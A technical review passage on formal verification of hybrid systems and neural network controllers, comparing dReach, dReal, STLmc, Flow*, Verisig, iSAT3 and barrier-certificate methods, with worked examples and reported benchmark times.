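Gao and colleagues write that dReach handles models beyond the scope of other tools, but their table of 19 runs gives times only for dReach. One model is an electronic oscillator whose equations contain sines of products of two variables. dReach took 0.97 seconds to rule out its goal at depth 11. This result shows that dReach can handle such functions, but it doesn't establish that other tools can't.

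Researchers at Pohang University of Science and Technology (POSTECH) in South Korea directly compared dReach, Flow*, SpaceEx, HyComp and their own model checker for hybrid systems, STLmc. POSTECH's *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic* summarizes the experiments, which accompany a 2025 journal article. The researchers tested properties that hold, so each tool had to cover all behaviour within the bounds. They allowed 20 jumps for linear models, 10 for polynomial models and 5 for models with differential equations, and stopped each run after 60 minutes.

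On a model of self-driving cars with nonlinear differential equations, dReach and STLmc each finished within a minute, but Flow* timed out. Researchers at POSTECH attribute the timeout to the model's trigonometric functions. SpaceEx accepts only linear differential equations and HyComp only linear models, so neither could run on this model.

dReach timed out on some linear models with many jumps, but STLmc did not. According to researchers at POSTECH, dReach lists every path through the modes. With two choices of next mode at each of 20 jumps, there are about a million paths. This weakens Kong and colleagues' claim that dReach copes well with complex mode changes. A SAT solver can reject many paths at once when they share a contradiction, but loses much of this advantage if each path has its own formula.

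Benchmarks for such solvers seldom test this ability. In a doctoral thesis on combining SAT solvers with differential equations, Kolarik calls the discrete part of existing problems fairly trivial and proposes a railway scheduling problem with many ordering constraints instead. The models in Gao and colleagues' table have at most eight modes.

The car result is good evidence that dReach can beat a flowpipe tool on nonlinear equations, but it covers one model and five jumps. The team that ran the test also built one of the competitors, and a specialist might have found better settings for Flow*. STLmc and dReach both use dReal for differential equations, so STLmc's similar time is not independent support for dReach's approach. STLmc's *Artifact* provides the scripts and logs, so other researchers can rerun the experiments.

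The comparison does not include iSAT-ODE, C2E2, CORA or Ariadne. The results on the three-variable system and the car model favor different tools, and neither supports a general ranking. They suggest that Flow* suits polynomial dynamics from a small starting set, and that dReach is worth trying when the equations contain non-polynomial functions and the number of jumps is small.

### STLmc and requirements with deadlines

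STLmc checks requirements written in signal temporal logic, which can express deadlines and durations, such as those for the Toyota engine, without an extra timer in the model.

STLmc checks whether a property holds with a margin ε by tightening the property by ε and searching for a violation. If there is none within the bounds, the original property holds with any margin smaller than ε. A reported counterexample may still satisfy the original property, but by too small a margin. For instance, the thermostat never exceeds 22 degrees, so it always stays below 22.05. With ε at 0.1, STLmc would look for a trajectory that reaches 21.95 and report it as a counterexample. This resembles dReach's false alarm on the same thermostat, except that the STLmc user has asked for the margin.

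STLmc also defines depth differently, since its bound N counts both jumps and the moments when part of the property becomes true or false. Yu and colleagues give the example of a sine wave, which can cross zero any number of times without a jump. A user who counts only jumps could therefore set N too low and miss violations.

For differential equations, STLmc can solve the problem in two steps. It first replaces the flows and invariants with true-or-false placeholders and finds the combinations of choices that the rest of the formula allows. It then sends these to dReal, several at a time. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, this method finished on every model with differential equations, while solving the whole formula directly always ran out of time. On linear and polynomial models the results were reversed, because the two-step method had too many combinations to list.

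Even small proofs can take a long time. For two connected rooms, each with a heater, Yu and colleagues found a counterexample to one property in 15 seconds but needed 819 seconds to verify another. The printed output for the longer run shows an easier property than the one in the text. It requires that at some time in the first 3 time units, the first room is at 13 degrees or more and stays there until the second is at 22 or less, with a margin of 1. Both rooms start between 18 and 22 degrees with the heaters off. The second cools from 22 to 21 in about 1.1 time units, while the first stays well above 14, so a few lines of arithmetic are enough to prove the property.

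### The state of dReal and dReach in 2026

dReach's page was still online in June 2026, but the solver behind it has been replaced by a version that appears to lack what dReach needs. Zufferey's slides from 2016 describe direct support for differential equations in dReal 3. Its GitHub page now sends users to dReal 4. The installation instructions for dReal 4 list the packages it requires, and CAPD is not among them. The options include nothing for differential equations either. By contrast, STLmc's settings for dReal 3 let the user choose the order of the Taylor expansion and the time step.

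Development of dReal 4 has also slowed. In October 2026, the newest release of dReal on the Python package index was still 4.21.6.2, and its version number suggests that it dates from June 2021. Its developers later added files for newer versions of Python. According to a GitHub listing from November 2024, dReal 4 was last updated in June 2024 and ProbReach in October 2024. These dates suggest that the solver is occasionally maintained rather than actively developed, and nothing here indicates new work on dReach.

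Running dReach on a neural control loop therefore probably requires dReal 3, whose integrator failed on the three-variable system. dReal 4 is still useful for questions that don't require solving a differential equation.

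## Verisig: a neural network rewritten as a hybrid automaton

To check a neural control loop with dReach or a flowpipe tool, a user first has to make the network part of a hybrid automaton. It can go in one of three places:

- **In the flow.** The network's formula replaces the control input in the differential equations. The controller then reacts continuously and adds no jumps.
- **In the reset.** A clock triggers a jump once per control period. The reset computes the network's output from the current state, and the output stays constant until the next jump.
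- **In modes of its own.** Each layer of the network becomes a mode, with differential equations whose solution at a fixed time is the layer's output.

Let a system with one variable, dx/dt = u, have the controller u = −tanh(2x), which is a network with a single tanh unit, and let x start between 0.8 and 1. If the controller acts continuously, then dx/dt = −tanh(2x), and after 0.1 seconds x lies between 0.709 and 0.904. If the controller reads x every 0.1 seconds and holds its output in between, x changes to x − 0.1·tanh(2x), which lies between 0.708 and 0.904. The results are close because the control period is short, and they would differ more with a longer period. For a controller that runs on a computer, the version with the held output is the accurate one.

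Verisig (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) translates a trained neural network into a hybrid automaton in which each layer has its own mode. It then combines this automaton with a model of the physical system (the plant) and passes the result to an existing reachability tool.

### A sigmoid as the solution of a differential equation

The translation relies on a property of the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)): its derivative is σ(1 − σ). To compute σ(z) for a given input z, Ivanov and colleagues introduce an artificial time s and follow the function g(s) = σ(s·z) from s = 0 to s = 1. By the chain rule,

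dg/ds = z·g·(1 − g), with g(0) = 1/2 and g(1) = σ(z).

The exponential has disappeared, and the right-hand side is a polynomial. The same works for tanh. The function h(s) = tanh(s·z) satisfies

dh/ds = z·(1 − h²), with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = tanh(z).

All units of a layer can run at the same time. Suppose a network has L layers, of which L − 1 are hidden layers with N sigmoid units each and the last is a linear output layer. Each unit needs two variables, its input z and its current value g. The next layer can reuse them, so 2N variables are enough for the whole network, plus one for s and one for the output u. The automaton has L + 1 modes:

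| Mode | Flow | Reset on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | none, takes no time | z = W₁y + b₁, g = 1/2, s = 0 |
| q₁ to q_(L−2), one per hidden layer | dg/ds = z·g·(1 − g) for each unit, until s = 1 | z = Wg + b for the next layer, g = 1/2, s = 0 |
| q_(L−1), the last hidden layer | the same | u = Wg + b for the output layer |
| q_L | none | back to the plant |

Here y is the state that the controller reads, and W and b are a layer's weights and biases. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the translation with two inputs, y₁ between 2 and 3 and y₂ between 1 and 2. The two hidden units receive z₁ = 0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1 and z₂ = 0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2, and the output is u = 3g₁ + 5g₂. The resulting automaton has three modes and four unit variables. All the weights are positive, so the output is lowest at the lowest inputs and highest at the highest, and u lies between 5.69 and 6.49.

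The printed definition omits one reset. Mode q_L has the invariant s ≤ 0, but s is still 1 when the last hidden layer finishes, and the jump into q_L does not change it. Under this definition, the automaton can never enter q_L, the mode that delivers the output, so any unsafe set that can be reached only after the first control decision would count as unreachable. Setting s to 0 in that jump fixes this.

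dReach users run a similar risk with the variable `time`, because a network mode needs one full unit. If a user set the limit to the control period of 0.1, no trajectory would get past the first layer.

The plant's variables and its clock stay constant while the network runs, so the model leaves out the time a real controller takes to compute its output.

### One control period written out

Suppose the unsafe set for the small loop is x ≥ 0.91 at the end of the first control period. The table shows two versions of the reachability formula, one with the network in a reset and one with the network as a mode. The reset version computes the first output in the initial condition.

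| Part of the trajectory | Network in the reset | Network as a mode |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1 and u₀ = −tanh(2x₀) | 0.8 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1, z₀ = 2x₀ and h₀ = 0 |
| Network | | h₀ᵗ = h₀ + ∫ z₀(1 − h²) ds, for s from 0 to 1 |
| Jump to the plant | | x₁ = x₀ and u₁ = −h₀ᵗ |
| Motion for 0.1 s | x₀ᵗ = x₀ + ∫ u₀ dt | x₁ᵗ = x₁ + ∫ u₁ dt |
| Goal | x₀ᵗ ≥ 0.91 | x₁ᵗ ≥ 0.91 |

Clocks fix the durations at 1 and 0.1. For a second period, the reset version adds the jump x₁ = x₀ᵗ, u₁ = −tanh(2x₁) and another 0.1 seconds of motion. The mode version adds a jump back to the network, with x₂ = x₁ᵗ, z₂ = 2x₂ and h₂ = 0, and repeats the remaining rows.

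Both formulas are unsatisfiable, since x cannot exceed 0.904 after one period. The solver can show this without splitting. It computes from the start interval that tanh(2x₀) lies between 0.922 and 0.964, so x ends between 0.704 and 0.908. This range is slightly wider than the true one because interval arithmetic treats x₀ and u₀ as independent.

The error grows with the number of periods. If dReal only propagated intervals forwards, after ten periods it would put x between −0.04 and 0.42, while the true range is 0.14 to 0.22. Near zero, each further period would widen the interval by up to 20 per cent, although the controller shrinks the true range by about 20 per cent. dReal would have to split the start interval to compensate, whereas Flow*'s Taylor models avoid most of the error.

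For dReach, replacing tanh with a differential equation has no obvious advantage. Because tanh always increases, dReal can bound it on an interval from its values at the endpoints, which is faster than integrating the equation and at least as accurate. This translation is useful for tools like Flow*, which work best with polynomials.

### Jumps for 100 control periods

Treating the layers as modes also multiplies the number of jumps. The next table shows the number of jumps for 100 control periods, or 10 seconds of the small loop. A modeller can remove two jumps per period by merging q₀ and q_L into the jumps to and from the plant.

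| Encoding | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| In the flow | 0 | 0 |
| In the reset | 99 | 99 |
| Layer modes, with q₀ and q_L merged | 199 | 299 |
| Layer modes as published | 399 | 499 |

The deepest dReal run reported by Gao and colleagues, on the heart-cell model, reached depth 55. At that depth, the reset encoding would cover 56 control periods, while merged layer modes would cover 18 for a network with two hidden layers.

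The difficulty depends on more than depth. Unless the plant itself has a choice of modes, the modes of a neural loop follow a fixed order, so dReach has only one path to examine. But the heart-cell run ended in delta-sat, whereas a safety proof needs unsat, and the run's formula had only 616 variables, or 11 per step. Layer modes for two hidden layers of 16 units need at least 32 variables for the units alone, each with a value at the start and end of every step. For a plant with two variables and 100 periods, the formula would have more than 20,000 variables.

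### What an algorithm can decide

The decidability theorem of Gao and colleagues also covers neural control loops if the plant meets the theorem's conditions. Ivanov and colleagues derive this by translating the network into a hybrid automaton, but the translation is not necessary. The sigmoid and tanh are computable, so the theorem also applies when the network is written directly in a reset. It also applies to networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, z), because the maximum of two numbers is computable.

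The encoding affects what delta means. With layer modes, delta loosens the equation of every unit in every period. In the example with u = 3g₁ + 5g₂, an error of delta in each unit's value shifts the output by up to eight times delta. A "delta-unsafe" answer may therefore depend on many small errors adding up inside the network.

Ivanov and colleagues also prove results about exact reachability, without a delta, for the network alone. The problem is to decide whether inputs from a given set can produce an output in another given set. For networks with one hidden layer, they show that this is decidable under some conditions. The proof replaces the inputs with exponentials. For a unit σ(2x), let w = e^(−x). The unit's value is then 1/(1 + w²), which is a ratio of polynomials, and Tarski's algorithm can decide any sentence about polynomials with rational coefficients. If the weights are fractions,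 the proof first divides the inputs by a common denominator d.

To keep the coefficients rational, the theorem requires that e^b be rational for every bias b in the hidden layer, and that e^(a/d) be rational for each endpoint a of an input interval. The published version also requires the network's parameters to be rational. These conditions would force every hidden bias to be zero, because e raised to any nonzero rational power is irrational. In the 2018 preprint of *Verisig* by Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, only the hidden layer's weights have to be rational.

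Ivanov and colleagues call their conditions mild because a tiny change to the parameters can satisfy them. No change is needed when the parameters are rational, as the numbers stored in a computer are, because all the exponentials are then powers of a single number, e^(1/D) for some whole number D. This number is transcendental, so a polynomial with rational coefficients cannot be zero at e^(1/D) unless all its coefficients are zero. An algorithm can therefore find the polynomial's sign at e^(1/D) by computing enough digits.

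With a second hidden layer, exponentials appear inside other exponentials, and the substitution no longer works. The question then has to be stated in the arithmetic of real numbers with an exponential function. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether this arithmetic is decidable, and it is if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Roughly, the conjecture is that numbers and their exponentials satisfy no polynomial equations beyond those that follow from the rules for exponents. If so, an algorithm could tell an exact zero from a very small number.

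In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) considered networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic activation function. They proved that exact verification of such networks is decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question, which was still open when they wrote, is yes. They also point out that if the user accepts a small error, finding a network's highest and lowest outputs is NP-complete, and therefore decidable.

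The result for one hidden layer does not extend to a control loop, even for a single period of the small example. The new state, x − 0.1·tanh(2x), contains both x and an exponential of x, and the substitution can remove only one of them. Schanuel's conjecture would settle this example, but it may not help when the plant's differential equations cannot be solved in terms of exponentials. For such loops, the theorem of Gao and colleagues is the most useful of these results, because it relies on neither an unproved conjecture nor a formula for the plant's solution.

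### Mountain Car

Ivanov and colleagues ran all their experiments with Flow*. One of them uses Mountain Car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error from rewards. A car in a valley has too little power to drive straight up the hill on the right, so it must first back up the hill on the left to gain speed. At each step, its position p and velocity v change as follows:

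- the new p is p + v
- the new v is v + 0.0015u − 0.0025·cos(3p)

The controller chooses u between −1 and 1. The car starts at rest at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.1u² points at every step. A controller is usually considered to have solved the task if it averages at least 90 points over 100 trials. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove that their controller scores at least 90 from every starting position. Their network had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid units and a tanh output.

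The network behaves very differently at different starting positions, and Flow*'s enclosures became too wide when it analysed the whole range of positions at once. Ivanov and colleagues therefore divided the range into 13 pieces.

| Starting position | Result | Steps to the goal | Time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.57 to −0.40 (10 pieces) | proved | at most 100 | 465 to 1,424 s |
| −0.58 to −0.57 | proved | at most 109 | 793 s |
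| −0.59 to −0.58 | proved | at most 112 | 1,307 s |
| −0.60 to −0.59 | not proved | | |

The twelve proofs took about three hours in total and cover 95 per cent of the range. For the first ten pieces, it was enough to bound the number of steps, because each step deducts at most 0.1 points and a car that arrives within 100 steps therefore scores at least 90. Only the other two proofs had to show that the controller uses less than full power.

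In the remaining piece, Ivanov and colleagues found a real failure. From −0.6 the car scores only 88, so it needs about 120 steps or more. A test based on the average score could easily miss this, because the controller does well almost everywhere else. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that few training runs started in that area and that more runs from there could improve the network. But the starting positions are uniformly distributed, so this piece should have received as many runs as any other of the same width. It may be more likely that the leftmost starts are harder, since the bounds on the number of steps already rise in the two neighbouring pieces.

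### A quadrotor that follows a plan

In the other experiment, a network steers a quadrotor along a planned path between obstacles. The model is much simpler than the quadcopter that Gao and colleagues analysed with dReach, with only six variables, three for position and three for velocity relative to the plan. The controller sets the pitch, roll and thrust directly. The network imitates a model predictive controller, which repeatedly computes the best action by predicting the quadrotor's motion. It has two hidden layers of 20 tanh units and selects one of eight actions, each of which sets pitch, roll and thrust to their minimum or maximum values.

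The quadrotor starts up to 5 centimetres from the plan in each horizontal direction. To avoid the obstacles, it has to stay within 32 centimetres of the plan in every direction for 30 steps. Ivanov and colleagues divided the starting area into 16 squares and proved that the quadrotor stays within this limit from all of them. Verification took between 647 and 3,534 seconds per square, or about seven and a half hours in total.

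The discrete actions made this task harder than Mountain Car. If the network chooses different actions for different states in the same set, Flow* has to follow each action, so the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The same would happen in dReach, where this loop would lose the advantage of having a single fixed sequence of modes.

### Scaling with the number of layers

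To find out how large a network Verisig can handle, Ivanov and colleagues compared it with a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They solved the MILP with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. The MILP encloses each sigmoid between straight segments and uses a yes-or-no variable for each segment to record whether the unit's input falls there. The two methods had similar accuracy when the MILP used about 100 segments per sigmoid. With that many segments, a network with ten layers of 128 units needs well over 100,000 yes-or-no variables.

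They trained networks for Mountain Car with 2 to 10 layers and 16, 32, 64 or 128 units per layer. They then measured how long Verisig and the MILP approach took to bound each network's output for starting positions between −0.52 and −0.5. The MILP approach was faster for small networks and for large ones with few layers, but its time grew exponentially with the number of layers. Verisig's time grew linearly, because Flow* repeats the same kind of computation in each mode. The time axes of their plots extend to 5 seconds for 16 units per layer and to 1,250 seconds for 128.

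The MILP times were also hard to predict. With 64 units per layer, Gurobi needed much less time for nine layers than for eight, which Ivanov and colleagues attribute to a special case that the solver could exploit.

The test shows that Flow* can handle a few hundred variables when their equations are this simple. But it covers one evaluation of the network from a narrow range of inputs, whereas a control loop evaluates the network again in every period, each time starting from the enclosure that the last evaluation produced. The largest networks in the closed-loop experiments had only 40 hidden units.

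### dReach and other solvers on neural loops

No one seems to have published a dReach run on a neural control loop. Ivanov and colleagues present dReach as a possible tool for their automata, but report that it could not handle more than a few dozen variables in the examples they tried. They don't give the models or run times. The preprint omits the word "not" from the sentence reporting this limit, but the context makes the intended meaning clear.

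Their experience applies to layer modes, which create most of these variables. A layer of 16 units adds 32 variables to the differential equations. If the network is encoded in a reset instead, the differential equations contain only the plant's variables, the held output and a clock, so dReach might get further. Its solver would still have to handle the units at every jump, and the intervals would still widen from one period to the next.

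Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence from dReal itself in *OVERT*, which presents a method for discrete-time loops with a ReLU network controller. They compared the method with dReal on formulas that write out such loops step by step, and judged that dReal did not scale. These formulas contain no differential equations, so CAPD cannot have been the cause.

The most detailed report on a smooth network used a related solver, iSAT3, and appeared four years before the published version of *Verisig*. In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015) studied a cart that moves along a rail to balance a pole. A network with two hidden layers of sigmoid units receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It sets the force on the cart every 20 milliseconds.

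iSAT3 does not support differential equations, so Scheibler and colleagues replaced them with ten steps of a Runge-Kutta method, a standard way of computing approximate solutions. One control period became more than 400 constraints. They did not bound the approximation error, so an unsat answer applies to the approximate model and does not prove that the real equations are safe. dReach would avoid this gap because CAPD's enclosures include the error.

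iSAT3 can also return a candidate solution, a small box in which each constraint has a solution on its own but all of them together may have none. This resembles a delta-sat answer, but without the guarantee that some point in the box satisfies every constraint to within delta.

The direct translation covered at most three control periods, or 0.06 seconds of motion, within a limit of 900 seconds. Scheibler and colleagues found two main causes of this poor performance. The solver ignores very small improvements to an interval so that it does not refine forever, and these losses add up over hundreds of constraints. It also processes the constraints in an unfavourable order and computes many intervals repeatedly.

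They therefore added five functions to the solver, one for the network's output and four for the next state of the cart and pole. The solver then handles only five variables per control period, because the intermediate results stay inside the functions. dReal similarly treats the whole flow of a system of differential equations as a single constraint.

| Property and number of periods | Direct translation | With the added functions |
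|---|---|---|
| Simple, 3 | 660 s | 0.40 s |
| Simple, 4 | more than 900 s | 0.43 s |
| Simple, 500 | out of memory | 75 s |
| Complex, 2 | 78 s | 0.48 s |
| Complex, 3 | more than 900 s | 0.98 s |
| Complex, 10 | more than 900 s | 1.74 s |

To check the simple property, the solver finds which states the system can reach from a given range, so it mostly computes forwards. For the complex property, it must find which inputs could have led to a given set of states, and a network is hard to run in reverse. The longest run covers 10 seconds of motion for the simple property but only 0.2 seconds for the complex one. The 500-period run also needed 1,024-bit precision, because the intervals widened so much that the usual 64 bits might not have been enough.

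Scheibler and colleagues conclude that, despite the large speedup, their method can handle only basic safety properties and rather short runs. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) describes the problem they studied as already challenging for networks with 26 nodes. *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (Grundt, Jurj and colleagues, 2022) later added a dedicated pruning step for the sigmoid to the solver.

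dReach could use the same idea. A pruning operator for a whole network would hide the units from the solver, and the delta-completeness proof would still apply if the operator met the conditions for well-defined pruning. Unlike layer modes, it would add neither variables nor jumps.

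## Certificates for all time, checked by dReal

A barrier certificate is a function of the state that is zero or negative at every state the system can reach and positive at every unsafe state, so it proves safety without a time limit. The user proposes a candidate function, and dReal searches for a single state that violates one of the conditions. The loop does not have to be written out period by period, as it is in the formulas for Verisig's automata.

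### Three conditions as three queries

Let the closed loop be dx/dt = f(x), where f already contains the network's formula, and let B be the candidate. The gradient ∇B lists the slopes of B in each direction, so ∇B·f is the rate at which B changes along a trajectory. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, use these conditions:

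| Condition | Query that must be unsat |
|---|---|
| B ≤ 0 at every initial state | an initial state with B > 0 |
| B > 0 at every unsafe state | an unsafe state with B ≤ 0 |
| ∇B·f < 0 wherever B = 0 | a state with B = 0 and ∇B·f ≥ 0 |

A trajectory starts where B is at most zero. To reach an unsafe state, it would have to cross B = 0 while B was not decreasing, which the third condition rules out.

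The small loop dx/dt = −tanh(2x), where x starts between 0.8 and 1, is easy to check by hand. Here x ranges from −2 to 2, and the unsafe states are those with |x| ≥ 1.2. The candidate B = x² − 1.21 is zero at x = ±1.1.

- At the initial states, B is at most −0.21.
- At the unsafe states, B is at least 0.23.
- At x = ±1.1, the rate of change is −2x·tanh(2x), or about −2.15.

All three queries are unsat, so x never reaches 1.2, however long the loop runs.

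Time does not appear in any of the queries. The rate at which B changes at a state depends only on f at that state, so the solver evaluates the right-hand side of the differential equation without solving the equation. dReal 4 is therefore sufficient without CAPD. The formula has one variable for each state variable and contains the controller only once. Adding units to the controller makes the expression longer but adds no variables.

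The argument assumes that the controller acts continuously. If the controller instead holds its output constant for each control period, the user has to compare B at successive readings, which usually requires enclosing the plant's motion between them. For a system with jumps, the user also has to check that no reset takes a state with B ≤ 0 to one with B > 0.

The queries cover only states inside the box of declared ranges. If the region where B ≤ 0 touches the edge of the box, a trajectory could leave there and return on the wrong side of the barrier. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap for a similar kind of certificate by also requiring that the flow never point outwards on that part of the edge. In the small loop, the region runs from −1.1 to 1.1, well inside the box.

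### Why a candidate needs a margin

An unsat answer is exact, so delta cannot produce a false proof, but it can prevent dReal from proving that a valid certificate is valid. For the small loop, B = x² − 1 is also a valid certificate. It is zero at the initial state x = 1, which the first condition allows. But delta-weakening turns the first query's x² − 1 > 0 into x² − 1 > −δ, which x = 1 satisfies for every positive delta. dReal may therefore return delta-sat however small delta is. With B = x² − 1.21, unsat is the only correct answer to the first query when delta is below 0.068.

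The third query contains the equation B = 0, which delta widens to the band where B lies between −δ and δ. An unsat answer is guaranteed only if the candidate's rate of change is below −δ throughout that band. A rate of −0.0005 at one point of the boundary is enough for safety, but it can lead to a false alarm when δ is 0.001.

Lyapunov functions raise the same difficulty. A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target state. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every trajectory that has not yet arrived. Its rate of change is also zero at the target, which leaves no margin there, so a solver with any tolerance finds apparent violations nearby. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) therefore excludes a small ball around the target, checking only states whose squared distance from the target is at least ε, with ε much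 larger than delta.

For the small loop with V = x², the weakened search for a state with V ≤ 0 accepts any x² between ε − δ and δ. Such values exist unless ε > 2δ.

### A car steered by a tanh network

Tuncali and colleagues applied barrier certificates to a car that follows a straight path at constant speed. The car's state is its distance d from the path and its heading error θ. The equations of motion simplify to dd/dt = V·sin θ and dθ/dt = −u, where V is the speed and u the steering command. A network with one hidden layer of tanh units computes u from d and θ. The researchers trained it with an evolutionary search that adjusted the weights to reduce the path error in simulations.

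The car starts at most 1 unit from the path, with a heading error of at most 11.25 degrees. It is unsafe if it is more than 5 units from the path or has a heading error of almost 90 degrees.

Tuncali and colleagues obtain candidates from simulations. They look for a quadratic function W of d and θ that is positive and falls along trajectories. At any given state, W depends linearly on its unknown coefficients, so every simulated trajectory yields linear inequalities, and a linear program finds coefficients that satisfy them all. dReal then searches the region between the initial and unsafe sets for a state where W falls too slowly:

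∇W·f ≥ −γ, with γ = 10⁻⁶

If dReal returns such a state, the procedure simulates the car from there, adds the resulting inequalities to the linear program and solves it again. Once dReal returns unsat, the procedure picks a level ℓ for which the ellipse W ≤ ℓ contains the initial set and avoids the unsafe set. The certificate is B = W − ℓ, and two further queries confirm the first two conditions.

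Checking that W falls everywhere between the two sets is stricter than the third condition. It removes the equation B = 0, and one unsat answer covers every choice of ℓ, but it rejects functions that fall on the ellipse and rise elsewhere. The constant γ adds little to the margin unless delta is smaller than γ. The paper does not give delta, but dReach's default of 0.001 is a thousand times γ.

The times below are averages over 30 runs with different initial simulations.

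| Hidden units | One query about W | Whole procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.25 s | 55 s |
| 100 | 4.1 s | 35 s |
| 300 | 379.8 s | 746 s |
| 500 | 379.4 s | 643 s |
| 700 | 19.1 s | 76 s |
| 1,000 | 50.4 s | 153 s |

A network of 1,000 units took only two and a half minutes, because these queries have two variables at every network size. Tuncali and colleagues conclude that the method scales well with the number of neurons, and they attribute the slow cases at 300 and 500 units to dReal's occasional poor performance. The larger networks may also have learned much the same smooth steering rule as the small ones. The experiment did not include plants with more state variables.

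The proof applies to the formulas that dReal received. Tuncali and colleagues assume that the deployed controller uses exactly the same weights and functions as those formulas, and do not model rounding on the car's computer.

### Training the controller and the certificate together

A quadratic function may not be flexible enough, and a controller trained without regard to safety may have no certificate. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) train a controller network and a barrier network together. The controller has 5 ReLU units. The barrier has 10 units, which use a smoothed ReLU because B must have a gradient.

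The method samples states on a grid (256 by 256 points for a car model similar to Tuncali's) and needs no simulations. It trains the two networks with a penalty for every sampled state that violates a condition. When the penalty reaches zero, the solver iSAT3, not dReal, searches for violations between the samples.

The first pair of networks for the car had zero penalty but failed this check. Zhao and colleagues then trained the networks to make B fall at a rate of at least 0.01 near the boundary, and the new pair passed. This margin has to cover the gaps between samples as well as the solver's errors, including those from replacing the smooth units with straight segments.

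With networks of the same size, iSAT3 took between 4.7 and 15.2 seconds for three systems with two state variables. It took 1,344 seconds for a bicycle with three state variables and 6,071 seconds for another system with three. The three-variable systems therefore took at least 88 times as long, although the systems also differ in other ways.

The first verified controller kept the car within the safety limit of 5 units but far from the path. A barrier certificate does not measure performance, so Zhao and colleagues added separate penalties to bring the car back to the path.

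Chang and colleagues use dReal inside the training loop. They train a tanh network as the Lyapunov function and adjust the controller at the same time. After each round, dReal searches for states that violate the conditions, and any it finds are added to the training data. A false alarm does no harm, because it only adds a training example. The process ends when dReal returns unsat.

The controller in this work is almost always linear, although the paper's title suggests a neural one. The controller starts from a standard linear design. The network that dReal has to check is the certificate.

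| System | State variables | Learning | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 s | 0.6 s |
| Path following | 2 | 36.3 s | 0.2 s |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 1,455 s | 51 s |
| Two-link robot | 4 | 6,000 s | 458 s |

dReal needed nine times as long for the robot as for the fan, which has two more state variables, so the number of variables alone does not determine the difficulty. Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300 to 600 per cent larger than those of the linear design. A region of attraction is a set of starting states from which the system is sure to settle.

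The guarantees for the fan and the robot are weaker than for the other two systems. Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions for both to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so an unsat result proves only the relaxed conditions. The excluded ball is also not negligible for the robot. Its radius is 0.1 (ε = 0.01), while the whole verified region has a radius of 0.5. The certificate can show that the robot comes close to its target, but not that it settles there.

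### Faster checkers since 2025

If the search for a candidate fails, the user learns nothing about safety, because the system may be unsafe or may have a certificate of a form that nobody tried. Checking time is a separate limit, and most of the recent work addresses it.

One successful technique is linear bound propagation. On a small region of states, the verifier encloses each tanh between two lines and combines the lines layer by layer, which gives linear bounds on the whole expression. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, tanh(x) is within 0.082 of 0.762x. As with Taylor models, matching terms can cancel, so the bounds are much tighter than those of interval arithmetic. If the bounds neither prove nor disprove a condition, the verifier splits the region, much as branch and prune does.

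Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extended the technique to gradients and compared it with dReal on identical tanh certificates:

| Units in each hidden layer | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | timed out |

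The three certificates of equal size belong to different systems. Where both methods finished, linear bounds were more than 300 times as fast as dReal. Some of this gain comes from the graphics card, which processes many regions at once. With linear bounds, the hardest case that Vertovec and colleagues report still took 2,147 seconds and three million regions, and they give no dReal time for it. These certificates show that some permitted control input keeps the system safe, so the tests contain no neural controller.

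Li and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN, a verifier that accepts a controller, a plant model and a certificate as one expression, and all three may contain neural networks. It can process tens of thousands of regions simultaneously. Li and colleagues write that it can in principle handle many of the problems that dReal handles and scales much better. It answers "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". With "falsified" it returns a state that violates the condition, which a delta-sat answer does not ensure. But it can always return "unknown" when time runs out, so the user loses dReal's guarantee of a definite answer for a chosen delta. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN to find sets that an AI-controlled system provably never leaves.

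These tools are still changing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that a newer version of α,β-CROWN's framework cut the problem size and running time for neural Lyapunov functions by more than half. *Hyperlyve* (2026) presents a competing tool that verified a Lyapunov network of 80 neurons in 1,519 seconds, while α,β-CROWN had settled none of the network's conditions after two hours. Hyperlyve's developers ran this comparison themselves and had to split each problem into several boxes for α,β-CROWN.

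*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) propagates whole sets of states through the network during training, which removes the need for a separate cycle of training and checking. For plants without a known model, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes an extension of the loop between learner and solver that first learns a model of the plant and then has the solver allow for a bound on the model's error.

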